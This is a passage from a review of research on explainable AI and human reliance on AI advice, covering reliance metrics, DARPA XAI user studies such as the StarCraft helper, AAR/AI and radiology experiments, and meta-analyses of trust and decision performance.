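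The two groups gave almost identical trust ratings, 4.40 with highlighting and 4.45 without on a seven-point scale, so the ratings alone would not have revealed the change in behavior. Across participants, however, those who reported more trust tended to switch to correct advice more often and resist wrong advice less often. This would be expected if trust mainly makes people follow an AI more often, whether or not it is right.

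Other experiments found clearer trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to correct advice more when explanations included examples than when explanations only marked important features. But people who saw examples resisted wrong advice less than people who saw no explanation, by between 1.0 and 24.6 percent. This effect is in the same direction as in the loan example, but the wide range leaves its size very uncertain.

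Reducing over-reliance can also increase under-reliance. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that made direct recommendations with one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. A third version, which offered analysis instead of a recommendation, reduced both when the AI performed badly. A design can therefore improve one rate without worsening the other, but a study has to report both rates to show this.

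*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why a combined score is not enough. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one overall recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice down by type of data. Yet people corrected wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0 percent) as with them (37.7 percent). The study also detected no difference between correct and incorrect advice in how explanations affected the rate at which people followed the AI. It therefore offers no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. When an AI is usually right, people can raise their appropriate reliance score just by following it slightly more often.

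### Trust and performance among sleep scorers

Few studies of reliance involve professionals doing their own work. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or online workers. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) instead recruited eight professional sleep scorers, all with at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics. Scorers review overnight recordings of patients' brain activity, breathing and movement, and mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to help diagnose disorders such as sleep apnea.

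Every scorer worked under four conditions. The AI either only suggested where arousals began, or also showed its confidence and the signals that had influenced it. It gave this help either from the start or as a check after the scorer had marked the recording alone. When the help came as a check, scorers answered both before and after seeing the advice, so comparing the two answers shows how the advice changed their work.

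Experts often disagree about arousals, so the researchers judged the results against two standards. One was the expert marks from the hospital data used to train the AI. The other was a consensus built from those marks and the eight scorers' unaided work. The table gives average F1 scores for recordings with a later check. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| | Judged by the AI's training standard | Judged by expert consensus |
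|---|---|---|
| Scorers alone | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Scorers after the AI check | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| AI alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The AI clearly moved the scorers toward the standard it had learned, but they did not improve overall when judged by the consensus. They added many marks and deleted very few. As a result, they found more of the real arousals, with recall rising from 0.69 to 0.84, but also accepted many false ones, and precision fell from 0.51 to 0.44. Kraft and colleagues conclude that, judged by the consensus, the scorers could not reliably distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

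Trust ratings were much more favorable. On a ten-point scale, the scorers gave the explained AI an average of 8.8 and the unexplained one 7.3. They rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4, so on average they trusted the explained AI slightly more than their own scoring.

Comparing a user's ratings with their performance can reveal misplaced trust. One scorer believed the AI had marked 95 percent of arousals correctly. Only 35 percent of the AI's marks were real arousals according to the consensus, although it missed very few. During the later checks, the scorer found 19 of the 20 real arousals they had missed when working alone, but added 80 false ones. Kraft and colleagues describe this person's trust as misplaced, but do not extend that judgment to the whole group.

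Even this case depends on the standard, since the same scorer improved from 0.44 to 0.56 when measured against the one used to train the AI. In one condition, with unexplained help from the start, this scorer reviewed only the AI's suggestions and finished in five minutes. Their arousal count was the most accurate of anyone in that condition because the AI happened to do well on that recording. Judged only by the number of correct decisions, the scorer would have done well despite a habit that could be dangerous with another patient.

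The study provides some evidence in favor of explanations. During the later check, measured against the training standard, the scorers' F1 score was 90 percent of the AI's score with explanations and 69 percent without them. But all eight scorers worked on a single recording per condition, so the difference may partly reflect the patients. Kraft and colleagues also warn that a high ratio can mean the scorers complied with the AI rather than did better work. Explanations roughly doubled the time the scorers needed.

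### When there is no agreed right answer

Calculating either rate requires a correct answer, and the sleep study shows that the results can depend heavily on who supplies it. The scorers agreed barely more often than chance, so someone who rejected a suggestion may have been under-relying by one standard and resisting a mistake by the other. Reporting results for both standards, as Kraft and colleagues did, at least lets readers see this. A bank has a similar problem, since it never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

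Even an expert panel could not give a single correct answer to much of what people ask language models. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore defines appropriate reliance more broadly, as relying on advice that is desirable or helpful and not on advice that is undesirable or unhelpful. Researchers can still measure reliance on each kind of advice separately, but they first have to decide what counts as helpful, and for whom.

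For personal and moral advice, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose among AI advisers that agree or disagree with them about the decision and the values behind it, rather than scoring accuracy. Suppose someone thinks they should report a colleague's misconduct out of fairness to others. One adviser might recommend reporting it to get ahead at work, and another might appeal to fairness but recommend staying silent. The person's choice would show whether they care more about the conclusion or the reasons, but not whether their trust was warranted, because people may prefer an adviser who shares their mistakes.

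### Answering first changes behavior

People who answer a question before seeing the AI's advice may treat it differently from people who see it immediately, because they have already thought about the case and may be reluctant to abandon their answer. Schemmer and colleagues cite evidence that answering first can reduce over-reliance, and suspect it contributed to the low correct-switching rates in their own experiment. An officer who normally sees the AI's recommendation as soon as she opens an application could therefore be more easily misled at work than in the test.

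Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the first answer instead. Researchers could collect answers from people who work without the AI, model how people answer each case, and predict what a participant would have done alone. This would leave the normal workflow intact, but the prediction would sometimes be wrong for a particular person. They regard both methods as approximations of real behavior and recommend comparing them.

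The workflow may also be worth changing. In the sleep study, using the AI as a later check led to more accurate arousal counts, judged by the training standard, than having it from the start. Six of the eight scorers still preferred to start with it. If a hospital adopted the later check, a test in which users answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again would match how its staff work.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

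The two rates give every mistake the same weight. In the loan example, explanations prevented four cases of under-reliance and caused two of over-reliance. If each case of over-reliance cost the bank more than twice as much as each case of under-reliance, the explanations would lose the bank money even though they raised accuracy.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose measuring results by their payoff, the value of each outcome to the decision-maker. They object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right, because people have to decide before they know. If an AI is right 95 percent of the time and nothing distinguishes its mistakes from its correct answers, following it is sensible even when it is wrong.

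Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it, which also resolves an apparent contradiction. The loan officer without explanations did worse than the AI, which suggests that she should have relied on it more. But by the traditional count, she accepted 16 of its mistakes and rejected only 6 of its correct recommendations, which suggests that she relied on it too much.

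The level of reliance can be defined as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Researchers can then compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. Suppose every correct decision is worth one point and the loan files contain enough information to expose every mistake. The ideal decision-maker would then switch to the AI's answer in 30 of the 40 disagreements and score 90.

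- Without explanations, the officer also switched 30 times. Her level of reliance was ideal, and she lost all 12 points by switching on the wrong loans.
- With explanations, she switched 36 times. Even perfect choices at that level would score only 84, so she lost 6 points by switching too often. Her actual score was 80, so she lost another 4 by choosing the wrong loans.

Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. To compare experiments, they divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining the person's and the AI's answers, which is 10 points here (90 − 80). The two losses suggest different remedies. Without explanations, telling the officer to trust the AI more or less would not have helped, because she needed a better way to recognize its mistakes. With explanations, her discrimination loss may have been smaller only because she switched almost every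 time, which left her few opportunities to choose badly.

The benchmark is hard to estimate because researchers must work out what the ideal decision-maker could have known. Not every mistake is visible in a real loan file, so the true benchmark would be below 90, and researchers need a statistical model of the task to estimate it. They also need to know what each outcome is worth. The two rates are easier to use in a small study because they require only a count of right and wrong answers.

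Stakes also affect behavior. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people over-rely on AI less when a correct answer matters to them, such as when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email, than when little depends on it, such as when they judge the mood of a tweet. Schemmer's participants earned 12 cents for each correct answer. Doctors and intelligence analysts have much more to lose from a mistake, so they probably differ from participants in an online experiment in how readily they resist wrong advice and accept correct advice.

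## What did the DARPA user studies find?

Each team in DARPA's program tested its own system on its own problem, within the shared framework that Gunning and Aha describe. No common test ranked the teams, so nobody can tell from the results whose explanations were best. The individual studies are still useful because they show people learning from explanations in some situations and ignoring or misreading them in others.

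### Choosing when to use an AI helper

Charles River Analytics let its participants decide when to use the AI, which gave them a strong reason to understand it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's final study, which used a small custom game in StarCraft II. The player uses two groups of five marines to defend a base against monsters that arrive three at a time, with different amounts of health. The player can control both groups or hand one of them to an AI helper. Each surviving marine earns 20 points and an undamaged supply depot earns 100, for a maximum of 300 per wave.

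The researchers deliberately made the AI fail in about a third of the waves. In certain situations, its marines stopped attacking and walked toward the enemy. This happened, for example, when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who knew this could take back control at the right moment, or use the other group of marines to lure enemies out of that quarter.

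Participants played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after studying explanations of its behavior. The AI was too complex to explain during play, so participants studied replays afterward. For any action in a replay, the interface showed which factors had led to it, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map, and highlighted them on the screen.

After the explanations, participants had better mental models of the AI and performed better with it. The team found no significant improvement in either without explanations. Participants made better choices about when to use the AI, and many changed how they played to keep it out of situations where it would fail. DARPA wanted this kind of appropriate reliance, and the results follow the order in the IHMC model, from explanation to understanding to performance.

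Druce and colleagues give no sample size or effect sizes in their article, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Participants also saw the explanations last, after practicing with the AI, so practice may account for some of the improvement. An experimenter introduced each part of the interface and led a tutorial, and participants read explanations aloud and reflected on their meaning several times before they explored freely. People who received only the interface, without this teaching, might have learned much less.

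### Wrong beliefs that were hard to change

The participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II. This caused problems because they were used to the AI opponents in commercial games, which developers design to behave as expected nearly all the time. After a few conspicuous failures, several participants called the helper terrible and were reluctant to use it again, although it did well in about two thirds of the waves.

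Others understood an explanation but refused to believe it, because no human player would fail that way. Many described the AI in human terms, for example as scared of big enemies. When the AI followed a rule as simple as attacking the nearest enemy, some participants credited it with goals and tactics. The Rutgers team found similar belief projection with photographs, where people expected an image classifier to see what they saw. Druce and colleagues had warned participants about the AI's abilities in advance, but this did not prevent the misunderstandings. Sharply contrasting examples of good and bad behavior, with consistent explanations of both, worked better.

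### Agents too complex or too shallow to explain

An earlier StarCraft II scenario had been too complicated, because an AI would have needed both an overall strategy and detailed control of its units to do well. Participants had no background in AI and about an hour with the explanations, and Druce and colleagues concluded that nobody could cover so many behaviors in that time. They suggest that people may work better with a simple, consistent AI than with a more capable one they can't predict.

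The team had a different problem with Amidar, an Atari game in which the player visits every part of a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies skillfully. The researchers wanted to generate explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and would otherwise have gone straight on". To check such claims, they removed the enemy and watched the agent. Its reactions made no sense, and its score collapsed after even small changes to the board. The agent had memorized good moves for familiar situations, so there were no general reasons behind its moves to explain.

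Other training methods reduced this problem without solving it. In CoinRun, a game designed to produce many different levels, the team used two methods to train agents on 10,000 variants. Agents trained with the better method then handled 90 percent of new variants, and those trained with the other handled 80 percent.

Even when an agent behaves consistently, developers have to choose which explanation to show. Druce and colleagues give the example of flowers that died because nobody watered them. The flowers would have survived if the gardener had watered them, or if the Queen of England had, but only the gardener's failure to water them seems like an explanation. An AI's decision also usually has many possible counterfactuals, and the team knew of no general way to rank them automatically.

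These failures limit what we can conclude from the final study. The researchers planted faults that followed fixed rules, some of which fit into one sentence. An agent like the one in Amidar fails in ways that no short rule describes, so users would have much more trouble learning when to take over from it.

### Showing an agent's predictions

The Oregon State team also suspected that the AI was part of the problem. In its 4-Towers experiment, no type of explanation had been best for every user and decision. Dodge and colleagues wondered whether people had struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent lacked a coherent model of the game. It had never learned to predict how the game would develop.

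The team therefore built a "model-based" agent, which predicts what will happen after each possible action and uses these predictions to choose. It played a new StarCraft II game called Tug-of-War, in which two AIs buy troops that march along two lanes toward each other's bases. The explanation showed the agent's predictions as a tree, which branched from the current state of the game to possible actions, the opponent's likely replies and the resulting states.

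Dodge and colleagues compared this agent with a "model-free" one, which did not predict future states. They recruited 22 students who had played real-time strategy games but had no expertise in AI, and assigned 11 to each agent. Both groups used the same interface, except that the model-free agent's tree had only one level. The researchers counted the statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on an explanation.

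| Type of statement | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: reads information from the explanation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference: draws a conclusion about the agent | 9 | 16 |
| Bug report: identifies a flaw or finds the explanation confusing | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |
| Participants who made any such statement | 5 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

The model-based explanations clearly got more people to engage with the agent's reasoning, but they may not have helped those people understand it better. A larger tree offers more to comment on, and the biggest increase was in statements that only read information from the display. Statements also counted whether or not they were correct, and the last category mixes people who found a flaw with people who were confused.

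### After-Action Review for AI

Watching these participants, the team noticed that they had to work out a method for using the explanations while also trying to understand the agent. It decided to supply the method. The US Army had developed the after-action review in the 1970s as a structured discussion of what happened in a training exercise, and hospitals and fire services later adopted it. Oregon State's version, After-Action Review for AI, has seven steps:

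1. A facilitator explains the domain, such as the rules of the game.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. For each decision under review, they establish what should happen. In the team's studies, participants wrote down what they expected.
4. The participant describes what the agent actually did.
5. The participant explains why it did so, with the help of the system's explanations.
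6. The participant draws a lesson from the decision, for example by proposing a change to the agent's behavior.
7. After the last decision, the participant draws lessons from all of them together.

The earliest study used index cards for the questions and drawings prepared in advance for the explanations. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues report that participants in the early studies said the process helped them organize their thoughts and think logically about the agent.

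*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) describes a controlled experiment in which the team then tested the process. The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience with real-time strategy games and had never taken an AI course. A coin flip assigned 33 to the review and 32 to a comparison group. Everyone saw the same explanations, wrote down what they expected the agent to do, watched its move and then looked for problems in its reasoning. The review group also had to explain why the agent had acted as it did and say what they would change. They examined the tree one row at a time and could label the problems they found.

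The agent's reasoning at the two decisions under review contained ten known faults. One was a prediction that its opponent would gain two immortals (a type of troop) in a single round, although the opponent had only one building that could produce them and each building makes one per round. The faults had arisen naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some of them because pilot participants had rarely noticed them.

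| | With the review | Without the review | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 | not given |
| Recall: share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% | 1.12 |
| Precision: share of reports that identified a fault | 18% | 12% | 0.51 |

The review had a large effect on recall and a medium effect on precision, as measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The evidence for the effect on recall is very strong (p < 0.0001), but the effect on precision was only just significant (p = 0.046). Improvement in both is encouraging because people who report more problems usually raise more false alarms too.

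Khanna and colleagues write that review participants were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. That figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. By average recall, the review group found about three times as many faults.

Even so, people using the review missed about three quarters of the faults, and fewer than one in five of their reports earned credit. The researchers think two-hour sessions were too short for the task. The scoring also lowered precision, because repeated reports of the same fault earned credit only once but all counted toward the total.

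The experiment can't show which part of the review helped, because the review combined extra questions, a fixed order of work and labels, and the review group also spent significantly longer on both decisions. Mental load, measured with a standard questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the groups, but 14 of the 65 participants did not complete the questionnaire. Participants who labeled problems with concepts from AI, such as "bad prediction", tended to score higher (r = 0.54), though this may be because more capable participants chose better labels.

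There was also no condition without explanations, so the results support guiding people through explanations but don't show how much the explanations themselves contributed. Dodge and colleagues concluded that explaining an AI is a form of education. On this view, researchers should first decide what users need to learn, then choose explanations and a test to match. The tutorials at Charles River fit this idea well.

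Carnegie Mellon also had people use a tool to look for faults in poisoned image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make mistakes whenever a hidden trigger, such as a colored patch, appears in the picture. The tool generates altered images that hint at the trigger, and a person examines and tests them. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than automated systems alone. The result favors combining people with software, but the comparison included no group of people without the tool, so it does not isolate the tool's effect.

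### Explanations after the decision

PARC's drone study produced a weaker result. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes COGLE, a system in which simulated drones deliver supplies to field units in the mountains. For each mission, users decide which of two AI-controlled drones is better. COGLE marks the risks of the drones' routes on a map and explains in words what each drone does and why, based on experiments that revealed what each is good at.

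One part of the project tested whether people who saw explanations after their decisions would learn to pick the better drone by themselves. The explanations had only a small effect. Stefik and colleagues later suggested that people would benefit more from seeing explanations before they decide, because an explanation could then help with the current mission even if the user learned nothing general about the drones. The study did not test this suggestion.

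Timing is probably not the whole problem. Charles River's participants also studied explanations after the event, yet they improved. They had to learn a few rules about when their helper failed, while PARC's participants had to judge how terrain, flight decisions and mission goals combined. In the 4-Towers experiment, where explanations also followed each decision, no group's predictions improved. Explanations of past cases may teach users little unless the lessons are simple enough to apply to new cases.

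### Radiologists and collapsed lungs

The Rutgers team, which worked with GE Healthcare on medical imaging, tested its explanations on seven radiology residents and a medical student (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Explainable AI for medical imaging*). The AI examined chest X-rays for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung.

The system explained each diagnosis with four other X-rays: one the AI had correctly marked as showing the condition, one it had correctly cleared, one it had wrongly marked, and one it had wrongly cleared. The researchers chose them with Bayesian Teaching, the method from the team's photograph experiment. They sampled 10,000 sets of four, trained a simplified decision rule on each set, and selected one that led the rule to the same answer as the AI. Each X-ray also came with a saliency map.

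In the first part, participants diagnosed each X-ray themselves, studied the examples and the maps, and predicted the AI's answer. Their predictions were right for six of the eight X-rays on average, ranging from five to seven. The AI was wrong on half the X-rays, so a radiologist who diagnosed every case correctly and expected the AI to agree would have predicted only four of its answers correctly.

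This result is weaker evidence of understanding than it appears, because the saliency map revealed much of the answer. The map showed the AI's estimate, for each point in the image, of how likely that point was to belong to a collapsed lung, and the AI based its answer on how many points had high estimates. Participants saw the map before they predicted, so they could often have read the answer from it. Turek reports that the radiologists predicted the algorithm better than they recognized the condition itself, which is less surprising if they had the map.

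The second part tested trust by showing participants the AI's answers for 16 more X-rays and asking whether they would certify the AI for similar images. They certified it in 46 of 64 cases where it was right (72 percent) and 25 of 64 where it was wrong (39 percent). Folke and colleagues interpret this as appropriate trust. But participants mostly certified the AI when they agreed with it, and in 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications they gave agreement as a reason. Someone with medical training can approve more correct diagnoses than incorrect ones without seeing an explanation from the AI.

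Participants saw saliency maps with all 16 X-rays but saw the four examples with only eight. The examples made no reliable difference. Because there was no condition without explanations, the study cannot show that the explanations as a whole made a difference. The best evidence that they did comes from participants' comments. Some declined to certify the AI even when they agreed with its answer, because it had looked in the wrong place or had done badly on certain types of case, such as lungs that had been operated on. These participants were judging how the AI would perform in future, which they could not have done from their own diagnosis of a single X-ray.

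### Systems that take advice

A user who finds a fault may want to correct it. DARPA left correctability out of its first-phase framework, but Berkeley researchers returned to the idea in their work on self-driving cars. *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) presents a driving system that accepts advice in ordinary language. A passenger can give it a goal, such as driving slowly in a school zone, or tell it what to watch for, such as a pedestrian who is crossing.

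Turek describes such systems as the counterpart of explainable ones because they take explanations from people and change their behavior. According to his presentation, advice in the form of written rules made the car safer and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone. The presentation gives no figures for either effect, so it is unclear whether the rise in trust matched the gain in safety.

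### Explanations that lowered trust or misled

*Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a Texas A&M study, tested whether explanations could keep people from trusting an AI too much. The team recruited Mechanical Turk workers and kept the data from 201 of them. Each worked through a queue of news stories, half of them fake, and chose 12 true ones to share. They could also report stories as fake or skip them. One group had no AI, and the other four had an AI that was correct about 75% of the time. One of those four saw no explanations, one saw heatmaps of the keywords that had influenced the AI, one saw how much weight the AI gave to related articles and their sources, and one saw both kinds of explanation.

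Of the stories shared by people working alone, 68 percent were true. The figure was 75 percent for people who had the AI and all the explanations, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.050). However, this second group did not do significantly better than people who had the AI without explanations. A study without that third group might have credited the explanations with a benefit that came from the AI's advice.

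The explanations did affect trust and reliance:

| | No explanation | Keyword heatmaps | Articles and sources | All explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' estimate of the AI's accuracy (actual: 75%) | 53% | 46% | 59% | 50% |
| Agreement with the AI | about 70% | 51% | about 70% | about 70% |

The heatmap group agreed with the AI far less than any other group (p < 0.001). Mohseni and colleagues argue that the heatmaps revealed the AI's reliance on keywords, and that people reasonably stopped trusting it as a result. Participants' comments support the first part of this argument. Almost 64 percent of the heatmap group mentioned the importance of keywords when they described the AI's reasoning, compared with 18 percent of the group without explanations.

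The numbers do not support the second part. The heatmap group rejected the AI's answer on 49 of every 100 stories. If the AI was right about 75 of every 100, the group rejected at least 24 correct answers, even if it caught all 25 mistakes. Every group underestimated the AI's accuracy, and the heatmap group underestimated it most. The heatmaps therefore seem to have caused under-reliance for the stories in the experiment. Distrust might still be wise if the AI had to judge very different news, for which its keywords could be useless.

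The heatmaps did not help people predict the AI either. The heatmap group correctly predicted 55 percent of the AI's answers and the group with all explanations 62 percent, and neither differed significantly from the group without explanations. Each person made only four predictions, so these percentages are rough. Across participants, those who predicted the AI better also shared more true stories (r = 0.31), which is consistent with the IHMC model, but people who paid more attention might have done better at both.

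UT Dallas and the University of Florida tested the effect of inaccurate explanations in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020). People searched and reviewed videos with an AI that recognizes activities, and the study varied how accurate the AI's explanations were. Users given inaccurate explanations performed significantly worse, and agreed with the AI significantly less, than users given accurate explanations or none. Because performance also fell, the lower agreement was not healthy skepticism.

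The order in which people see an AI's mistakes can also mislead them. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues had people use a similar system to check whether kitchen staff in cooking videos followed a set of rules. The AI handled some rules well and others badly. Some participants saw its strengths first and others saw its weaknesses first, and some in each group were shown explanations.

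Users who saw the AI's weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Those who saw its strengths first had a more accurate idea of what it could do well, but they relied on it too much and made significantly more errors. This result doesn't fit the IHMC model's prediction that better understanding leads to better performance.

### The program's own conclusions

Turek's presentation lists DARPA's main conclusions from the user studies. It cites the report on the first-phase evaluations, so some of the conclusions may rest on earlier experiments than those described here. The studies support the conclusions to very different degrees.

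The first conclusion is that users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions over systems that only provide them. None of these studies tested this directly, and Texas A&M's results suggest that the preference depends on the explanation. Participants given keyword heatmaps checked the AI's predictions significantly less often than participants given all the explanations.

DARPA also concluded that explanations improve performance only when the task is difficult enough. The 4-Towers experiment fits this conclusion, because most people could predict what the agent would do at some decisions without help. Charles River made its game difficult enough for the AI to be useful, but did not compare it with an easier one. Charles River's abandoned scenario and PARC's drone missions suggest that a task can also be too complicated for explanations to teach people much in the time available.

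The claim that explanations help more when the AI is wrong has some support. Charles River's participants learned when their helper would fail and planned around it. The results of the earlier Rutgers experiment with photographs were more mixed. Folke and colleagues report that saliency maps helped people detect the classifier's errors, while examples helped them recognize when it was right. DARPA adds that explanations are particularly valuable for edge cases, unusual situations at the limits of what a system can handle. That is harder to confirm from these studies because the researchers at both Charles River and Rutgers made mistakes common, which gave participants far more chances to learn from them than a user who sees one error in a hundred cases would have.

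The evidence that the mental effort of interpreting explanations can hinder performance comes mainly from Oregon State. In the 4-Towers experiment, the group with both types of explanation ran out of time most often and made the worst predictions at some decisions. Khanna and colleagues add that the most effective explanations in the team's earlier research also imposed a significantly higher mental load.

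Only Berkeley's work supports the conclusion about advice. The remaining conclusion is that measurements can change over time, and the UT Dallas experiment on first impressions helps explain why. Two people can use the same AI with the same explanations and end up relying on it to different degrees because one happened to see its mistakes earlier. An evaluation that measures reliance only once may therefore partly reflect the order of its test cases.

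## Do later studies find that explanations help users?

Studies from outside DARPA's program suggest that explanations have small effects on average. Users trust explained systems slightly more. They also make better decisions with an explained AI than alone, but most of the improvement comes from the AI's advice rather than its explanations. The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies.

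### Understanding

No meta-analysis appears to have pooled the effect of explanations on users' understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* covers 97 papers that tested explanations on people and sorts them by four outcomes: trust, understanding, usability, and how well people perform together with an AI. Studies do measure understanding, but in ways that are hard to average. In the 4-Towers experiment, for example, explanations improved people's written accounts of the agent but not their predictions of its moves, so a meta-analyst would have to decide which result to count.

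Haag (2026) avoided this problem in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* by excluding 15 reports in which participants had to predict a model's output. This made the remaining studies easier to compare, but it left the largest recent analysis of explanations and decisions without the best-known test of understanding.

The evidence on understanding consists of individual experiments, and their results vary widely. Accurate overlays helped people predict an AI's answers about jagged curves, while GPT-4's explanations of its own answers barely improved people's predictions. Explanations can teach people something about an AI, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much they usually teach.

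### Trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies, most of which measured trust with questionnaires. The average correlation between a system's explainability and users' trust was 0.196, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Atf and Lewis call this moderate in their abstract, but their own scale classes correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 as weak. At that correlation, differences in explainability would account for about 4 percent of the variation in trust.

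The results behind this average also vary widely, and about 78 percent of that variation seems to reflect real differences between the studies rather than chance. A correlation also doesn't establish that explanations caused the trust, since people who already trust a system may judge its explanations more kindly.

Even if explanations strongly increased trust, that would not necessarily be good, because an explanation that lowers trust by exposing a bad system counts as a failure in a meta-analysis of average trust. Atf and Lewis recommend that designers focus on making systems trustworthy, which they can control, instead of trying to raise trust directly.

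### Decisions

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared the decisions of people given no AI help, an AI's predictions, or predictions with explanations. Predictions tended to make people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that adding explanations made a meaningful difference. People had some ability to tell the AI's correct predictions from its mistakes, and explanations did not significantly change that ability.

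The first meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), covered 44 studies from nine papers. Later researchers cite it both for finding that explainable AI improves people's performance and for finding that explanations often improve it no more than the AI's predictions alone. Both findings can hold because people may perform much better with an explained AI than with no AI, but hardly better than with an unexplained one.

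Haag's meta-analysis covers three times as many papers (27, with 33 studies) and separates the two comparisons. It reports Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

| Comparison | Participants | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations vs. no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations vs. AI without them | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

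If scores follow a bell curve, a random person using an AI with explanations would outscore a random person working alone about 64 percent of the time. They would outscore a random person using an AI without explanations about 53 percent of the time, barely above chance.

Even the small benefit of explanations may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or from dropping many participants after the experiment. The effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the average effect could be zero but is very unlikely to be large.

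These figures apply to tasks with a limited set of answers that are either right or wrong. Haag also excluded studies where people saw the explanations only after each decision, as in PARC's drone study, and studies where the same people worked both with and without explanations. The results do not show whether explanations teach people something that helps them later.

### Beating the person and beating the AI

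People using an AI that explains its advice can do better than they would alone, but worse than if they had accepted all of the advice. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it human augmentation when a person with an AI outperforms the person alone, and synergy when the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or creates images, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers.

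| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Person with AI vs. person alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Person with AI vs. the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |
| Role of explanations | No significant difference to either result | Larger gain over the person alone (p = 0.002) |

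Both analyses found augmentation without synergy, on almost entirely different sets of studies. A little arithmetic shows why augmentation is so much easier. Suppose that whenever a person and an AI disagree, the person follows the AI at random in a share s of cases. On average, the result is:

Accuracy together = (1 − s) × person's accuracy + s × AI's accuracy

If the AI is more accurate than the person, following it more often always helps, but the result can never exceed the AI's own accuracy. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy on their own, the AI alone reached 73 percent, and people using the AI reached 69 percent. People could also have reached 69 percent by following the AI in a random 78 percent of the cases where they disagreed with it.

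To beat the AI, people have to follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. They did this when the same experiment asked them to identify birds. People alone were right 81 percent of the time and the AI alone 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. Across the 2024 data, human-AI pairs did better than either member alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46) and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

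An explanation that makes advice more convincing will therefore help people do better than they would alone if the AI is better than they are. It will help them do better than the AI only if it is more convincing when the advice is right than when it is wrong. The loan officer in the earlier example did better than they would have alone, but not better than the AI.

This could also explain the favorable result for explanations in the 2026 analysis, which concerns how much better people do with AI than alone. If explanations make people follow a strong AI more often, that improvement will grow even if people get no better at spotting errors. The result is also tentative, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis for future experiments. They tested many features of the experiments separately without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed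 in other ways, such as in their tasks.

### Why results conflict

Some findings only seem to conflict. The four outcomes in the survey of 97 papers can change in different directions, so explanations may count as a success in one study because users liked them and as a failure in another because decisions did not improve. The choice of baseline has a similar effect, as the two comparisons in Haag's analysis show.

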